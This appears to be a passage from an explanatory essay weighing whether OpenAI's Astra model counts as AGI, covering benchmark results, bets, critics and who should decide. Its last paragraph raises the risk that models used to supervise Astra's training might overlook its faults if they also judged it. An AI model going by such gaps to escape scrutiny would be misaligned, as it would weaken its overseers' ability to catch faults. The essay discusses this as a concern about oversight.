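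The society also excluded OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which many people would have counted as evidence. OpenAI disclosed the result within days of the two statements, but a more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. The result is evidence of OpenAI's progress, but it doesn't show that Astra can discover proofs of this kind.

### Eight tasks out of ten

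Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus pointed to ten tasks he had agreed on in late 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the two bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of the tasks by the end of that year. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. At these odds, Brundage would expect to break even only if AI had about a 91% chance of succeeding.

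The ten tasks include following a film well enough to laugh at the right moments, mastering a new video game within hours and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes a comment Marcus wrote when Astra came out, saying that as far as he knew no AI had yet done any of the ten.

This is a much better procedure than a post on X. Two people who disagreed about the likely result fixed the tasks, the threshold and the deadline in advance, and left the decision to a panel of judges. Each had a reason to object to a test that favoured the other.

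The threshold is hard to defend as a definition of AGI, however. A reader of Marcus and Brundage objected that three of the tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, which very few people could produce. A system that did the other seven perfectly would still fall one task short, and almost every well-educated adult would fail too. Failing would therefore not be good evidence against general intelligence, although passing would be strong evidence for it, as Marcus and Brundage intended.

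### The best case on each side

Supporters of the claim can answer the long-standing objection that language models succeed only on problems like those in their training. Astra had no instructions for the ARC-AGI-3 games and had to learn each one by playing. It kept track of the rules with notes in its own shorthand, and when ARC Prize let it run code in a separate test, it built its own planning tools. OpenAI could have trained it on similar games, some of which are public, but that training would not have included the rules of the games in the test.

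Brockman puts more weight on Astra's use of computers. Earlier systems usually needed a special connection to each piece of software, whereas Astra can work through the screen like a person, so in principle it can use almost any office program. In OpenAI's demonstrations it formatted a legal contract, laid out a circuit board and built a 3D game. A single system that can do all this is general in a way that a chess program is not.

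The research company Forrester offers the most orderly argument in favour. It published its criteria in August 2025, more than a year before the launch. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* applies them to Astra and finds that it builds its own tools, learns within a session and can collaborate to a limited extent. Forrester concludes that AGI has arrived and is in the first of four stages, and accuses sceptics of shifting the standard for AGI towards superintelligence.

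Setting the criteria early was good practice, but they are not fully consistent. Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains, yet a system reaches its first stage by working in one domain under close supervision. A critic could accept every fact in Forrester's assessment and still conclude that the system it describes falls short of AGI. Forrester also notes that Astra loses what it learns in a game when the run ends, which would count against Astra under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues.

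Toby Walsh, who proposed the meta-Turing test, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. This is only a prediction, but anyone can test it. A single failure would not matter much, since capable adults also have odd gaps, but a long list of failures would show that Astra lacks ordinary competence despite its success in games and office software.

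Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, two pioneers of AGI research, have other doubts. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less reading and computing power than today's models. ARC Prize's cost figures lend Bach some support. Its semi-private set has 55 games, so the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while a human participant received between about $13 and $18. But cost is a weak objection to calling a system intelligent, because computing can get cheaper without any change in what the system can do.

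Investors did not react as if AGI had arrived. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang's post, although shares in companies closely tied to OpenAI rose. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that share prices reflect too many things to be a good signal and that interest rates are a better one. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about a point to real interest rates, and Astra had barely moved them. Investors have a strong incentive to be right, but they are predicting growth, so interest rates might hardly change if AGI arrived and companies took decades to use it well.

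On this evidence, Astra can learn simple, rule-bound games at least as efficiently as people when it keeps its memory, and it can do a wide range of office work with uneven success. That meets the looser definitions of AGI. The public evidence on the stricter ones is either missing or unfavourable, so Huang claimed more than anyone had shown when he said that AGI has arrived.

### Who should decide

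A developer should supply evidence about its model but should not decide whether the model is generally intelligent. OpenAI knows more about Astra than any outsider. It can test the model without safeguards, read its hidden reasoning and compare it with systems that nobody else has seen. But it also has the most to gain or lose from the verdict, and its interests can change, as they did when the contract with Microsoft stopped depending on AGI. In the same period as Brockman's claim, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Brockman was stating a personal belief, which did not commit the company to anything. Outside checks are also needed for a practical reason. OpenAI revised five of its published results after the launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

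Letting users decide for themselves, as Brockman suggests, would keep the company's interest out of the verdict, but each user sees only a few kinds of work. Goertzel and someone who fills in tax forms could reach opposite conclusions from their own experience without either being wrong.

ARC Prize did the job of a benchmark body well. It published the flattering and unflattering scores together, explained the difference and claimed no more than its test could support. But it is not completely disinterested. It said in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that it looked forward to designing future benchmarks with OpenAI and others. It also exists to measure the gap between current AI and AGI, so it would lose its purpose if it declared the gap closed. Other people can check its work because it publishes its testing software. Still, a body that specialises in one kind of test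 is poorly placed to judge every ability that a definition of AGI might include.

An expert panel can judge a wider range of abilities if it includes people who know about language, robotics, mathematics and the workplace. Its independence depends on who appoints it. Marcus and Brundage are a good model because they wanted different results and agreed on the terms before either knew the outcome. OpenAI and Microsoft also had opposed interests, and a panel acceptable to both might have settled their dispute fairly. But neither company represented anyone else, and they were free to drop the question when it became inconvenient. A panel that speaks to the public should publish its definition before it looks at the evidence, and each member's vote and reasons afterwards. Experts will disagree, and publishing the votes would show people whether a "yes" passed by only four to three.

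No public authority certifies AGI, as The Next Web notes. A regulator could demand evidence that a company would rather keep private, and courts and voters could hold it to account in ways they cannot hold a benchmark body, but it would probably need outside experts. Governments also have their own interests in the verdict, since one might want the prestige of announcing the first AGI and another might avoid a verdict that would oblige it to act. There is little reason for an official verdict unless a law or public contract depends on it. In that case, a public authority should probably set the definition, appoint a panel and give it access to the system, but leave the decision to the panel.

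Machines could do part of the panel's work. A program already counts the actions in ARC-AGI-3, and another could apply a written definition to thousands of results. Letting a language model give the verdict would be riskier. OpenAI used other models in a significant role to supervise Astra's training, and if one of them judged Astra, it might again overlook faults it missed during training. People also can't question a program in court or vote it out of office. If a program declared Astra to be AGI because of the 99.9% score, a person would still have to answer for giving the program that score instead of the 62.7%.
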